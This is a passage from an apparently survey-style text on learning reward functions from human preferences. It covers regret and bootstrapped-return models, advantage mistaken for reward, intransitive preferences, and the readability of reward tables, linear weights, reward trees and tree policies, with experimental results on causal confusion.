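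Fitting a reward with the regret model is also slower, because finding the optimal values for each candidate reward function requires solving a planning problem. Knox and colleagues avoid doing this repeatedly by preparing a set of policies in advance and recording the expected number of times each one encounters each feature of the task, such as a coin. The value of a policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum of these counts, and the highest value in the set approximates the optimal one. This works if the set includes a policy close to the best one, which may be hard to ensure in a complex task. The reward function in the delivery game had only six weights, which leaves little room for shaping, so this restriction probably does more for readability than the preference model does.

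### Learning the advantage and calling it reward

Most methods assume that people compare sums of rewards rather than regret, and fit a number g(s, a) to each step on that basis. The fitted g approximates the reward if that assumption holds, but it approximates the optimal advantage if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens when someone then plans with g as though it were a reward.

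With the exact advantage, nothing goes wrong. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and the others are negative. The proof that planning still works takes three steps:

1. No number is positive, so no policy can have a total above 0.
2. Every state has an action with the number 0, and a policy that always takes such an action has a total of exactly 0. The best value of every state is therefore 0.
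3. The value of an action is its own number plus the expected value of the next state. Since the next state is always worth 0, the value of an action is just its own number.

The best actions are therefore those with the highest advantage, which were also optimal under the true rewards. The discount factor makes no difference because it only multiplies values of zero.

The proof also shows that planning is unnecessary. Value iteration on exact advantages returns a value of zero in every state, and picking the action with the highest advantage in each state already gives the policy. An agent that learns by trial and error does benefit from using advantages as its reward, because each action's advantage immediately shows whether it was a good choice. Across 100 random grids, agents learned faster with exact or estimated advantages as their reward than with the true reward.

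### Loops that trap the planner

The best action in a state rarely has an estimated advantage of exactly zero. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't even determine the overall level of the estimates.

In the errand where the robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches Desk, with no time limit, the true advantages are 0 for moving and −1 for waiting. If the learner's estimates are both 1.2 too high, moving gets +1.2 and waiting gets +0.2. Choosing the higher number in each state still takes the robot straight to Desk. But a planner that treats the numbers as rewards will keep it at Dock, because waiting there earns 0.2 per step indefinitely, while going to Desk ends the errand with a total of 2.4.

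Knox and colleagues define a loop as a segment that starts and ends in the same state. If the best loop has a positive total, the planner never finishes the task, since it can collect that total forever. If every loop has a negative total, the planner always finishes, even when the task, such as patrolling, should continue indefinitely.

They tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated regret-based preferences. In 1,005 runs, planning with the estimates performed the same as choosing the highest estimate in each state. In 73 of the other 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which approach would do better, and in the last two both approaches were close to optimal. The mistake is often harmless, at least in small grids, but they could not explain why the best loop's total is positive in some runs and negative in others.

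Their remedy is to extend segments that finish early with extra steps in the final state, each with a reward fixed at 0. In the errand, the learner could then compare a segment that goes from Dock through Corridor to Desk with one that goes from Corridor to Desk and then takes an extra step in the final state. Neither segment has any regret, so people should choose each half the time. The inflated estimates total 2.4 for the first segment and 1.2 for the second, so fitting the even split pushes the estimate for moving from Dock down to 0. In tests on 30 grids, the extra steps brought the highest estimate in each state much closer to zero, but not to zero. Planning without them performed poorly.

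A blunter remedy is to subtract the highest estimate in each state from all the estimates there. On the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between planning and picking the highest number. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it works only if people judge by regret. If the learned numbers were the office robot's true rewards, the subtraction would turn the 3 points for a step at Desk into 0, and the robot would never leave Dock. Picking the highest number without planning would also keep the robot at Dock.

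Under either model of how people judge, value iteration can turn the learned numbers into a good policy, provided that the loops cause no problems. Someone who skips the planning is relying on the numbers being advantages.

### Reading an advantage as a reward

A planner may not need to know which of the two it has, but a reader does. For the robot with its four-step limit, the true rewards and the optimal advantages are:

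| Place and steps left | Reward: wait | Reward: move | Advantage: wait | Advantage: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock, 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Dock, 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dock, 1 or 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corridor, 3 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Corridor, 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Corridor, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Desk, any | +3 | – | 0 | – |

At the robot's first step, waiting has a higher reward than moving but a lower advantage. Someone who mistook the advantages for rewards would conclude that the owner dislikes idleness and doesn't mind wear on the motors. They would also miss the 3 points per step at Desk, which are the reason for the whole trip. The robot has no choice to make there, so the advantage is zero.

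The advantages also vary with the number of steps left, while the rewards don't. Waiting at Dock has an advantage of −3, −1 or 0 depending on how many steps are left, so a table with a single entry for it must combine these into one number that isn't correct for any of them.

If the highest entry in a table is about the same in every state, the table may hold advantages rather than rewards. Exact advantages always have this property, even after a constant is added to all of them. The robot's true rewards don't, since their highest entries in each state are 0, 0 and 3. The test isn't conclusive, because a real reward function could have this property too.

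Replanning with the old advantages after the environment changes does not help. The three-step proof does not depend on the dynamics, so the planner will find the old policy optimal in any new environment. In the office with sticking doors, the robot would keep the policy that was best before the doors began to stick.

Rewards learned from real people show some sign of this mixing. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues learned from human choices seemed to express rewards that the people anticipated. A reader can't tell from such a function whether an event was good in itself or only likely to lead to something good.

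### Separating goals from beliefs

People anticipate outcomes based on how they think the environment works, and they can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot in a row of cells with a treasure to its right. A person who believes the row wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer to see it go left. If a learner has the correct model, in which the row has a dead end, and is built on the assumption that the person shares that model, it can account for the choice only by assigning a large reward to the left end.

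They propose that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is its partial return plus the value that they place on its final state:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

V represents the person's own expectations and need not be accurate. The learner fits r and V together. The preference for going left then appears as a high V at the left end, and r can still assign reward only to the treasure.

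Two questions about the office robot would help show which model a person's choices follow. The first compares moving with waiting at Dock when four steps are left. Regret and bootstrapped return both predict that people will usually choose moving, while summed reward predicts that they will usually choose waiting. The second compares staying at Desk with moving from Corridor to Desk when two steps are left. Regret predicts an even split, because each is the best action available from where the robot starts. The other two models predict a 0.98 probability of choosing the robot that stays at Desk, because already being there is the better position.

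Marklund and Van Roy prove that r and V can be separated under two assumptions. The person's preferences over complete futures must follow some reward function, and the person must compare segments by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the environment, which can be false. Any r and V that reproduce all the preferences then give the right r, up to a constant that depends on what the person expects.

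They also work out what a learner with unlimited data would recover if it assumed the wrong model. "No" means that the learned reward may not match the person's goals:

| How people judge | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
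| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The last column looks best, since summed reward is the special case in which V is zero everywhere. However, no learner in the table handles the third row, where people judge by advantage and hold false beliefs about the environment. This is a serious gap, because the evidence from the delivery game favours judgement by advantage, and people's beliefs about unfamiliar environments are often false. In the second row, "yes" applies only to the current dynamics, because what the learner recovers may still be an advantage.

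Separating goals from expectations also depends on people ignoring how good a segment's starting state was. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state to the model, which would cover regret in deterministic environments. But with free terms at both ends of the segment, the learner could add potential-based shaping to r and cancel it with those terms, which would mix goals and expectations again.

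If the bootstrapped model describes people correctly, it is an improvement for a reader because it puts what the person wants in one table and what they expect in another. Value iteration can then use the first table with the correct dynamics. But the model takes a lot of data to learn. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two artificial judges shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same rewards from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range, even though the model has only 50 numbers. It needed even more when the expectations were larger. Comparing segments that end in the same state helped, because V then cancels.

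### Preferences that no reward can express

All these models assume that the person's choices come from some reward function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that a reward function can represent someone's preferences over random histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when the same step comes before two different futures. The theorem allows the discount factor to vary between transitions, so a reader might need a table of discounts as well as a table of rewards.

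People can reasonably violate these axioms. Continuity, for example, requires roughly that a large enough chance of a benefit can outweigh a small enough chance of a harm. An owner who puts safety strictly first might reject any increase in the risk of injury, however many more deliveries it would allow. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which such preferences need a reward with two components, the second of which matters only when options tie on the first. It also shows that optimal policies keep many of their usual properties. Two tables in a fixed order of priority would still be fairly easy to read, arguably easier than one table that uses a huge penalty to represent the priority.

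Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose three colleagues vote on where the robot should park each hour:

- The first ranks Desk above Corridor and Corridor above Dock.
- The second ranks Corridor above Dock and Dock above Desk.
- The third ranks Dock above Desk and Desk above Corridor.

The group prefers Desk to Corridor, Corridor to Dock and Dock to Desk, each by two votes to one. No set of scores for the three options can reproduce this cycle, although each colleague's preferences are consistent. One person can produce the same cycle by preferring whichever option is better on two out of three criteria.

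To deal with such cases, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) drop the single reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*. Their Markov decision contest assigns each pair of state-action pairs a margin that measures how strongly people prefer one to the other. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on average in a comparison of their long-run behavior. For the parking problem, the best policy chooses among the three places with equal probability. A robot that always parked at Desk would lose the vote to one that always parked at Dock.

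An optimal policy may have to be random, but Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some policy based only on the current state is optimal, as long as no policy can trap the agent in one of several separate parts of the environment. A linear program can find such a policy, and its size grows modestly with the problem. For the car problem, which has 100 states and three actions, the program has 401 variables, whereas there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ deterministic policies.

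Hedged Policy Iteration replaces value iteration for larger problems. In each round, it scores each action against the current policy's typical behaviour and shifts probability towards the actions that score well. At the end, it averages the policies from all the rounds. The gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

They tested it on 13 simulated movement tasks, only two of which had circular preferences, and concluded that it learns significantly faster than an earlier preference-based method. They report that in 12 of the 13 tasks, its confidence interval was higher than the other method's or overlapped it. The intervals of two equally good methods would probably overlap too, so this count mostly shows that the new method was rarely worse.

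The contest replaces the reward table with margins between state-action pairs. A reader can look up how any two pairs compare, but there may be no overall ranking. A problem the size of the car also has 44,850 margins instead of 300 rewards.

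## Forms of reward a person can read

The car problem needs only 300 rewards, but someone seeing those 300 numbers for the first time would struggle to say what they amount to. Looking up any one of them is easy, though, so whether the table is readable depends on what the reader wants to do with it. There are at least four things a person may want from a learned reward:

- to survey the whole of it and know what it rewards and penalises
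- to explain a single output, by seeing why a given state and action received that reward
- to trace a number back to the preferences that produced it
- to predict what would happen if a number, or one of the preferences, were different

Four common forms of reward perform very differently on these tests. A linear reward assigns a weight to each named feature of the situation, such as distance to the goal. A reward tree sorts situations into groups with yes/no questions and gives each group one reward.

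| Form | Survey | Explain | Trace | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward table | Only if it is short or fits in a picture | Look up one entry | Direct with ridge regression | Replan with the new number |
| Linear weights | Easy if the features are few and distinct | Multiply and add | Direct with ridge regression | Replan, but one weight affects many states |
| Reward tree | Feasible at about 20 leaves | Follow the tests | Possible, through estimated returns | Easy for a leaf's reward, hard for a preference |
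| Neural network | No | Only as unlabelled arithmetic | No simple route | Only by running or retraining it |

A neural network isn't readable, mainly because its internal quantities have no names. One with 30 inputs and three hidden layers of 256 units has about 140,000 weights. Anyone can give it a situation and get a reward, but a person wouldn't recognise the steps of the calculation. Each preference also adjusts a large share of the weights during training, so no weight can be traced to a particular preference.

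### Tables and the meaning of "relatively"

The robot's five-entry table passes all four tests. Ridge regression makes its entries especially easy to trace, because each estimate is a weighted sum of the person's answers. A reader who finds it odd that moving has a positive reward can see that the whole 0.024 comes from one answer, the preference for C over A.

Predicting the effect of a change takes a little planning. Under the true rewards, trajectory B earns 6 at Desk and incurs two move penalties, so the robot should stay at Dock once the penalty for a move exceeds 3. That threshold isn't in the table, but value iteration will find it for a table of any manageable size.

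As a table grows, the first test it fails is surveying. A 50 × 50 grid with four actions has 10,000 entries. Reading them at one per second would take almost three hours, and by the end few people could describe the pattern. A picture sometimes helps. The car's 300 entries fit into three coloured 10 × 10 squares, one for each action, with position along one side and speed along the other, but the table for a machine with six measurements can't be drawn this way.

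Novoseller and colleagues called these rewards "relatively" interpretable, and they can be much easier to read than a policy. The river has 12 rewards, but its best actions can depend on the number of steps left, so a full policy for its 50-step episodes lists 300 actions. The car has 300 rewards, while its full policy lists up to 50,000 actions. A policy represented by a neural network has no such list to read. But a reward table can still be far too long for a person to read.

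### Linear weights on named features

A linear reward shortens the list by scoring features instead of individual states and actions:

R(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_F x_F

Here x₁ to x_F are the values of F named features and w₁ to w_F are their weights. The robot needs two features, one that is 1 when it moves, with weight −1, and one that is 1 when it is at Desk, with weight +3. These two weights replace the five-entry table and make it explicit that the penalty for moving is the same everywhere, which readers of the table would have to notice for themselves.

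Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, give a more realistic example. Their simulated jet has to turn and fly in formation with another aircraft, and the reward they wrote for it is:

R = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error)

The up error is the angle between the two aircraft's upward axes. A reader can see at once that the jet should get close to its partner and keep their upward axes aligned, and that one unit of misalignment is penalized as much as ten units of distance. But the largest weight doesn't necessarily belong to the most important feature, because measuring distance in different units would change its weight without changing the task.

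The formula can only express what its features allow. In a second task, the jet should chase the other aircraft at a distance of exactly 20. A weight on distance can favour being nearer or farther away, but not a distance in between. Someone could add the feature "how far the distance is from 20", but they would need to know the target distance already, and that is what is meant to be learned. Bewley and colleagues therefore describe linear rewards as easy to interpret but too limited for complex tasks.

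Overlapping features cause the same ambiguity as state-action pairs that always occur together. The researchers' list of 30 features includes both the distance between the aircraft and the horizontal distance between them, so one may have a fitted weight near zero only because the other's weight already accounts for their shared effect.

### How to grow a reward tree

A reward tree can represent thresholds and combinations of features while staying fairly short. Each internal node tests one feature, such as whether altitude is below 50, and each leaf holds one reward. The tests divide the feature space into boxes, one for each leaf, and every situation in a box gets that leaf's reward.

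*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to fit such trees to preferences, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined it. Fitting every test and reward at once is computationally intractable, so the method has four stages.

It begins by ignoring what happens inside the trajectories and estimating a return gᵢ for each trajectory i as a whole. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the most probable estimates minimise

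Σ log(1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ))

where the sum covers every case in which the person preferred trajectory j to trajectory i. The method then shifts the estimates so that either the lowest or the highest is zero, and rescales them so that their standard deviation equals the average trajectory length.

In the second stage, the method shares each return equally among the trajectory's steps and averages the shares within each leaf. If trajectory i has Tᵢ steps and spends nᵢₗ of them in leaf l, the leaf's reward is:

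rₗ = Σᵢ (gᵢ / Tᵢ) · nᵢₗ / Σᵢ nᵢₗ

A leaf therefore gets a high reward if most of the steps in it come from trajectories that people liked.

To grow the tree, the method starts from a single leaf and adds one test at a time. Let E be the number of preferences that the tree gets wrong, meaning that it fails to give the preferred trajectory the higher return. A tie counts as wrong. The method tries every leaf, every feature and every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the data. For each candidate it recalculates the leaf rewards, and it keeps the test that reduces E the most:

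best split = argmax over l, f, c of [ E(tree) − E(tree with leaf l split on feature f at c) ]

Growth stops when no single test reduces E or when the tree reaches a size limit, which the aircraft experiments set at 100 leaves.

Finally, the method prunes the tree. It removes one test at a time until a single leaf is left, each time choosing the removal that leaves the fewest errors. This produces a series of ever smaller trees, from which it picks the one that minimises

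E + αL

where L is the number of leaves and α is a penalty for size. The aircraft experiments used α = 0.005. If that applies to the share of wrong preferences, which is how the researchers plot the errors, each extra leaf has to correct at least five preferences in every thousand.

The original version estimates the returns by least squares under Thurstone's preference model, which uses normally distributed noise instead of the logistic curve. It chooses the tests that most reduce the variance of the return shares within each leaf, the standard rule for regression trees. This is fast but doesn't directly optimise how well the tree predicts the preferences. The original version also estimates each leaf's uncertainty and uses it to choose which pairs to show people, favouring trajectories that might be very good. The refined version compares each new trajectory with randomly chosen older ones.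 It also regrows the tree from scratch after every episode, because the researchers found that a tree which only grew from its previous state got stuck with poor early tests.

### A tree for the robot

Suppose the person compares the robot's four familiar trajectories and, apart from the tie between C and D, always prefers the one with the higher true return. That gives five preferences. Suppose also that the first stage works perfectly and recovers the true returns of 0, 4, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D. (The rescaling doesn't affect the choice of tests, so the example leaves it out.) With one leaf, all four trajectories have the same predicted return, so all five preferences count as wrong. Three tests could come next:

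| Test | Reward if yes | Reward if no | Predicted returns of A, B, C, D | Preferences wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the robot moving? | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.20, 1.60, 1.60, 1.60 | 2 |
| Has it left Dock? | 0.531 | 0.219 | 0.88, 1.81, 1.81, 1.50 | 1 |
| Is it at Desk? | 0.625 | 0.292 | 1.17, 1.83, 1.50, 1.50 | 0 |

The last test gets every preference right, so the tree stops growing at two leaves. It can be summarized in one sentence: a step at Desk is worth more than a step anywhere else. The tree is shorter than the ridge regression table and less misleading, because it doesn't suggest that the owner likes the robot to move around.

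This tree also leaves out the penalty for moving. Value iteration on it still sends the robot straight to Desk, but when the robot is at Dock with one or two steps left, waiting and moving have equal value. In the office with sticking doors, the robot's expected true return is between −1 and −0.25, depending on how the planner breaks such ties, compared with +0.125 when it plans with the true rewards.

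Adding tests to the tree wouldn't necessarily restore the penalty. If the tree had a separate leaf for each of the five state-action pairs, both moves would get a reward of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for waiting at Dock and 0.25 for waiting in Corridor. Even with all eleven possible trajectories and their exact returns, the averages would rank both moves above both kinds of waiting, which is the reverse of the true order. Least squares would recover the correct differences from the same returns.

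The averaging rule causes this error. A leaf's reward measures how well trajectories that pass through the leaf tend to turn out, which depends on everything else in those trajectories. The leaf's reward is therefore partly a value, even when people judge strictly by summed reward. The tree works as a reward function because growth and pruning select leaves whose averages, when summed, happen to rank trajectories correctly.

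Bewley and Lecue accepted this because they had first tried fitting the leaf rewards by least squares and found it brittle and much slower. It gave extreme rewards to leaves that only a few very good or very bad trajectories visited, even if only for a single step. It was slower because every candidate test required refitting all the leaves together. A ridge penalty might have reduced the extreme rewards, but it wouldn't have made the method faster.

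As with a reward table, the signs of the rewards in a tree need care. Shifting the returns so that none is negative, or none is positive, gives every leaf the same sign. This makes the tree tidier, but a tree with only negative rewards doesn't show that the person disliked everything. The choice of sign can also change the agent's behaviour in one of the aircraft tasks, a landing whose episodes can end early.

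### Following a tree back to the preferences

The strongest argument for trees is that a reader can do a lot with one. Bewley and colleagues analysed a 17-leaf tree for the chase task, in which the jet must keep the other aircraft in view without dropping below an altitude of 50.

The explanation of a single flight lists the leaves that the flight passed through. In one 20-step flight, the reward started fairly high and rose over the first 16 steps as the jet closed in on its target. The reward then fell sharply when the jet dropped below an altitude of 50. As text, the explanation resembles a short program, with nested conditions and the steps at which each one held.

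They also asked why low altitude had such a poor reward. Its leaf contained only 30 steps, from four of the 200 flights. The neighbouring leaf covered similar situations above the altitude threshold. In the data, 49 preferences compared a flight that visited one of these leaves with a flight that visited the other, and in all 49 the preferred flight stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. A reader who doubts the reward can replay those flights. Inspecting trees in this way has also exposed faults in them.

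A leaf's reward depends on more than those 49 preferences, however. It depends on the estimated returns of the trajectories in the leaf, and each return depends on every comparison its trajectory took part in and, indirectly, on comparisons among that trajectory's opponents. Changing one answer would shift many returns a little and might change the best first test, which could rearrange the whole tree. A person can therefore easily predict how editing a leaf will change a flight's total, but will find it hard to predict how editing a preference will change the tree. Bewley and Lecue chose their method partly because the alternatives were more sensitive to small changes in the data.

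The order of the rewards is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between them. In their main tests, Bewley and colleagues used a noiseless judge, whose answers rarely if ever contradict one another. When answers are consistent, no finite returns fit them best, as in the logistic fit of a reward table, so the estimates depend partly on when the fitting stops. The rescaling sets the overall spread of the rewards but doesn't correct the relative sizes of the gaps.

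### How well the trees work

Bewley and Lecue tested their trees on four simulated tasks: crossing a maze with lava to reach food, landing a spacecraft, balancing a pole and driving a car to a goal. They used 600 to 620 preference labels per task, which they estimate would take a person about an hour to provide.

In one set of tests, a program labelled pairs of trajectories by comparing their true returns. The trajectories came from an agent trained on the original hand-written reward. A new agent then trained on the reward tree alone. It performed as well as the original agent on the pole and car tasks and slightly worse on the other two. The tree for the maze task had nine leaves.

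The researchers then asked 62 people to compare the same trajectories, without telling them the true rewards. The resulting trees gave good policies for the spacecraft and the pole, only slightly worse than those from simulated labels, but failed on the maze and the car. The method succeeded on the tasks that participants had ranked as easier to judge. Bewley and Lecue attribute the failures mostly to causal confusion, because the trees rewarded features that accompanied success in the data but did not cause it.

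In a final test, one person gave feedback while the agent was still learning. In the first runs on the maze and the spacecraft, the researchers froze the tree after 100 trajectories, and the agent's true performance then declined as it kept optimising a reward that was only roughly right. When they spread the same number of labels over more of the training, the agent performed almost as well as the original agent. This is encouraging, but it comes from one person, two tasks and one successful run of each.

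None of the trees learned from human labels tested an action, so their rewards depended only on the state. The robot's tree, for example, uses where the robot is but not whether it moves. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, but suggest that future methods might do well with state-only rewards. Such rewards are shorter and easier to read, although they cannot penalise an action for the wear and tear it causes.

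The aircraft experiments were harder. The state includes the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of two jets, and the researchers chose 30 features after consulting engineers. The tasks were to fly in formation (Follow), keep behind an erratic target (Chase) and approach a runway (Land). Each run used 1,000 simulated preferences over 200 flights, about 5% of the possible pairs.

Bewley and colleagues report a regret ratio, which compares an agent using the learned reward with one using the true reward and with a random policy:

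regret ratio = (return with true reward − return with learned reward) / (return with true reward − return of random policy)

All three returns are true returns. A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and a ratio of 1 means that it worked no better than acting at random. The table gives the median of ten runs, with the best run in brackets:

| Task | Neural network | Tree, splitting on preference errors | Tree, splitting on variance |
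|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The trees had about 20 leaves. Using a tree instead of a network lowered median performance by 4% to 12% of the gap between random and ideal behaviour. The new splitting rule reduced the median loss on all three tasks, most of all on Follow.

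Trees do worst on Follow, the task with the simplest true reward, which is the three-term formula given earlier. This makes sense because a tree can only approximate a smooth slope with flat steps, and each step needs its own leaf. A linear reward with the right three features would fit Follow exactly, but the comparison did not include one. The researchers suggest that trees catch up with networks as the true reward gets more complicated, but say that three tasks are too few to establish this. The most readable form depends on the task, and it would be sensible to try a linear reward before a tree.

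The negative ratios mean that an agent did better with a learned reward than with the true one. This could not happen with exact value iteration, which would find the best policy for the true reward. These agents used PETS, which looks only ten steps ahead in episodes of 20 to 25 steps. At each step, it tries 200 sequences of actions in a learned model of the dynamics, takes the first action of the most promising sequence and then plans again. A learned reward that rewards good manoeuvres earlier can help a planner with such a short horizon, and the researchers also think that better shaping may be the reason. If so, some of the best-performing rewards were good partly because they differed from the true reward.

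The earlier experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning, so neither set of results tests readable rewards combined with exact value iteration. Like Dueling Posterior Sampling, PETS keeps rewards separate from dynamics. But its dynamics model is five neural networks, so a person who has read all 20 leaves of the tree still can't work out by hand what the jet will do. Bewley and colleagues hope to explain plans as alternative paths through those leaves, which would help.

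Accuracy on the preferences did not reliably indicate how well an agent would perform. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted more preferences correctly than the networks did, but the agents that used the trees performed worse.

Cutting either the preferences or the flights to a quarter caused no major drop in the trees' performance, and on all three tasks about 20% of the answers could be wrong before performance got much worse. The gap between trees and networks generally narrowed as conditions got harder. The project is meant to capture the judgement of fast-jet pilots, who can recognise good flying more easily than they can define it. No pilots have yet supplied preferences, and Bewley and colleagues leave that for future work. They also propose fitting a separate tree to each expert, so that a reader could see where the experts disagree.

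### One reward for each human value

People who disagree often want the same things to different degrees. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the reward. They learn a separate reward for each of several named values, such as safety or comfort, and combine them with weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

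R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

The method assumes that people largely agree about what safety or comfort means, so it uses the same rewards R₁ to Rₘ for everyone and varies only the weights. It sorts people into groups and learns one set of weights for each group.

For the robot, the values might be delivery, which gives +1 for each step at Desk, and upkeep, which gives −1 for each move. An owner's weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the robot's original rewards divided by four. Trajectory B earns two points for delivery and loses two for upkeep, so the robot should leave Dock only if its owner gives delivery more than half of the weight, and this one number for each owner explains who gets deliveries.

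To learn a reward for each value and the weights on those rewards, the method needs two kinds of answer. People say which trajectory better serves each value and which they prefer overall. The first kind determines what each reward means, and the second determines the weights. This is more work for people, but it prevents the method from learning components that have no name.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people in two environments. In one, 15 firefighters balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what, and in the other, 28 drivers balance reaching their destination against comfort and pedestrian safety. On comparisons held back from training, the learned rewards reproduced 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences and 91% of the drivers'. An existing multi-objective method reproduced 92% and 89%. For single values, agreement was 95% or more among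 the firefighters, but only 75% for comfort among the drivers.

The weights are easy to read. In one run, the four groups of firefighters put about 0%, 32%, 55% and 100% of their weight on professionalism. Each component, however, is a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units, so a reader can see how much a group cares about professionalism but not what the network scores as professional.

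The weights also depend on the scale of each component. If the robot's delivery reward were +2 for each step at Desk instead of +1, the same owner's weights would be 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. The owner would look more concerned about upkeep although their preferences had not changed. In the driving environment, the learned rewards can range from −100 to 100, so comparing the weights of two values there requires knowing how large each component usually is. Different weights may also lead to the same behaviour, since some groups with distinct preferences ended up with the same policy.

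*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted sum in problems with a finite number of states and actions, so one could in principle list each component in a table. One of its two test cases is route choice on a map inspired by Shanghai's roads, where correlations between the values make a driver's weights harder to learn.

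### Making the policy readable instead

Someone who mainly wants to know what an agent will do could read its policy instead of its reward. A decision tree can also represent a policy, with an action in each leaf instead of a number. The robot's policy tree would be short: move from Dock if at least three steps remain, move from Corridor if at least two remain, and otherwise wait.

Milani, Zhang and colleagues, in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, let people choose among such trees. Their algorithm, PASTEL, shows a person two complete policies and asks which is better. It describes each policy by four features: the reward it earns, the depth of the tree, the number of leaves, and whether the tree uses a particular input or action. It then fits a linear score to the person's choices:

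v(policy) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + θ₄f₄

An evolutionary search uses this score to generate new trees. It swaps branches between high-scoring trees, makes random changes and keeps the new trees that score well. The person then compares some of the results, which improves the estimate of the weights θ.

PASTEL needed few comparisons to come close to the best policies that the search could find. It scored 0.99 after 20 comparisons on a pole-balancing task and 0.98 after 40 on a task about steering round potholes, where a score of 1 is the result of running the same search with the person's true weights. Without the search, PASTEL could choose only from its initial set of trees, and the scores fell to 0.89 and 0.94. The users were again simulated, and their preferences were linear in the same four features that PASTEL used, which favours the method.

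PASTEL starts from a task whose reward somebody has already written, so it doesn't replace reward learning. It uses that reward to train an expert policy, extracts the first trees from the expert, and then treats the reward earned as one of four features. The comparisons show which kind of policy a person prefers for a task they already know.

A reward defined on a whole policy can capture preferences that a state-action reward cannot. For example, a preference for a decision tree with at most ten nodes concerns the policy as a whole, so it cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards for individual steps. The same often applies to fairness, which people usually judge across all the cases that a policy handles.

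A readable policy also makes behaviour much easier to predict, since the reader can follow the tests without a planner or a model of the dynamics. But like any bare policy, it doesn't include the reasons for the actions. The robot's tree doesn't show why the robot stays at Dock when two steps remain, so the reader can't use it to work out what the robot should do once the doors begin to stick.

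## What reading a learned reward has revealed and missed

People mostly inspect a learned reward to find out whether it contains a mistake. The standard automatic check is to hold back some comparisons and count how many the reward predicts correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a reward can pass this check and still be nearly useless. They trained neural-network rewards for three simulated robot tasks, with about 52,000 comparisons for each, which a program labelled from the true reward. Then they trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true one:

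| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward scored its own bad policy above the good one, so poor policy training doesn't explain these failures. The main problem was causal confusion, which means rewarding something that merely accompanied preferred behaviour in the data. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions shrank as feeding went better, and the network rewarded smaller values. But the difference becomes negative behind the patient's head, so the learned reward ranked a spoon there above one in the mouth.

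Tien and colleagues then tested what made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the true reward does not depend on joint angles or speeds, and performance fell almost linearly as they included more of these inputs. The arm learned to fold up and spin because high speed was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. Noisy labels also did damage that could not be detected from accuracy on held-out comparisons. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

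Missing information was just as harmful. When the network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited observations.

The robot failed at scratching even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. It improved sharply only when the researchers added an input recording whether it had just completed a scratch. This is encouraging for readable rewards, since linear weights and trees also depend on someone supplying meaningful features.

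### Faults that people found in reward trees

Bewley and Lecue diagnosed a similar failure by reading a tree. In their car task, RoboCar, the goal appears in a random place and the car always starts facing right. They learned the tree from 62 people's comparisons, and it produced policies that sometimes reached the goal and sometimes ignored it.

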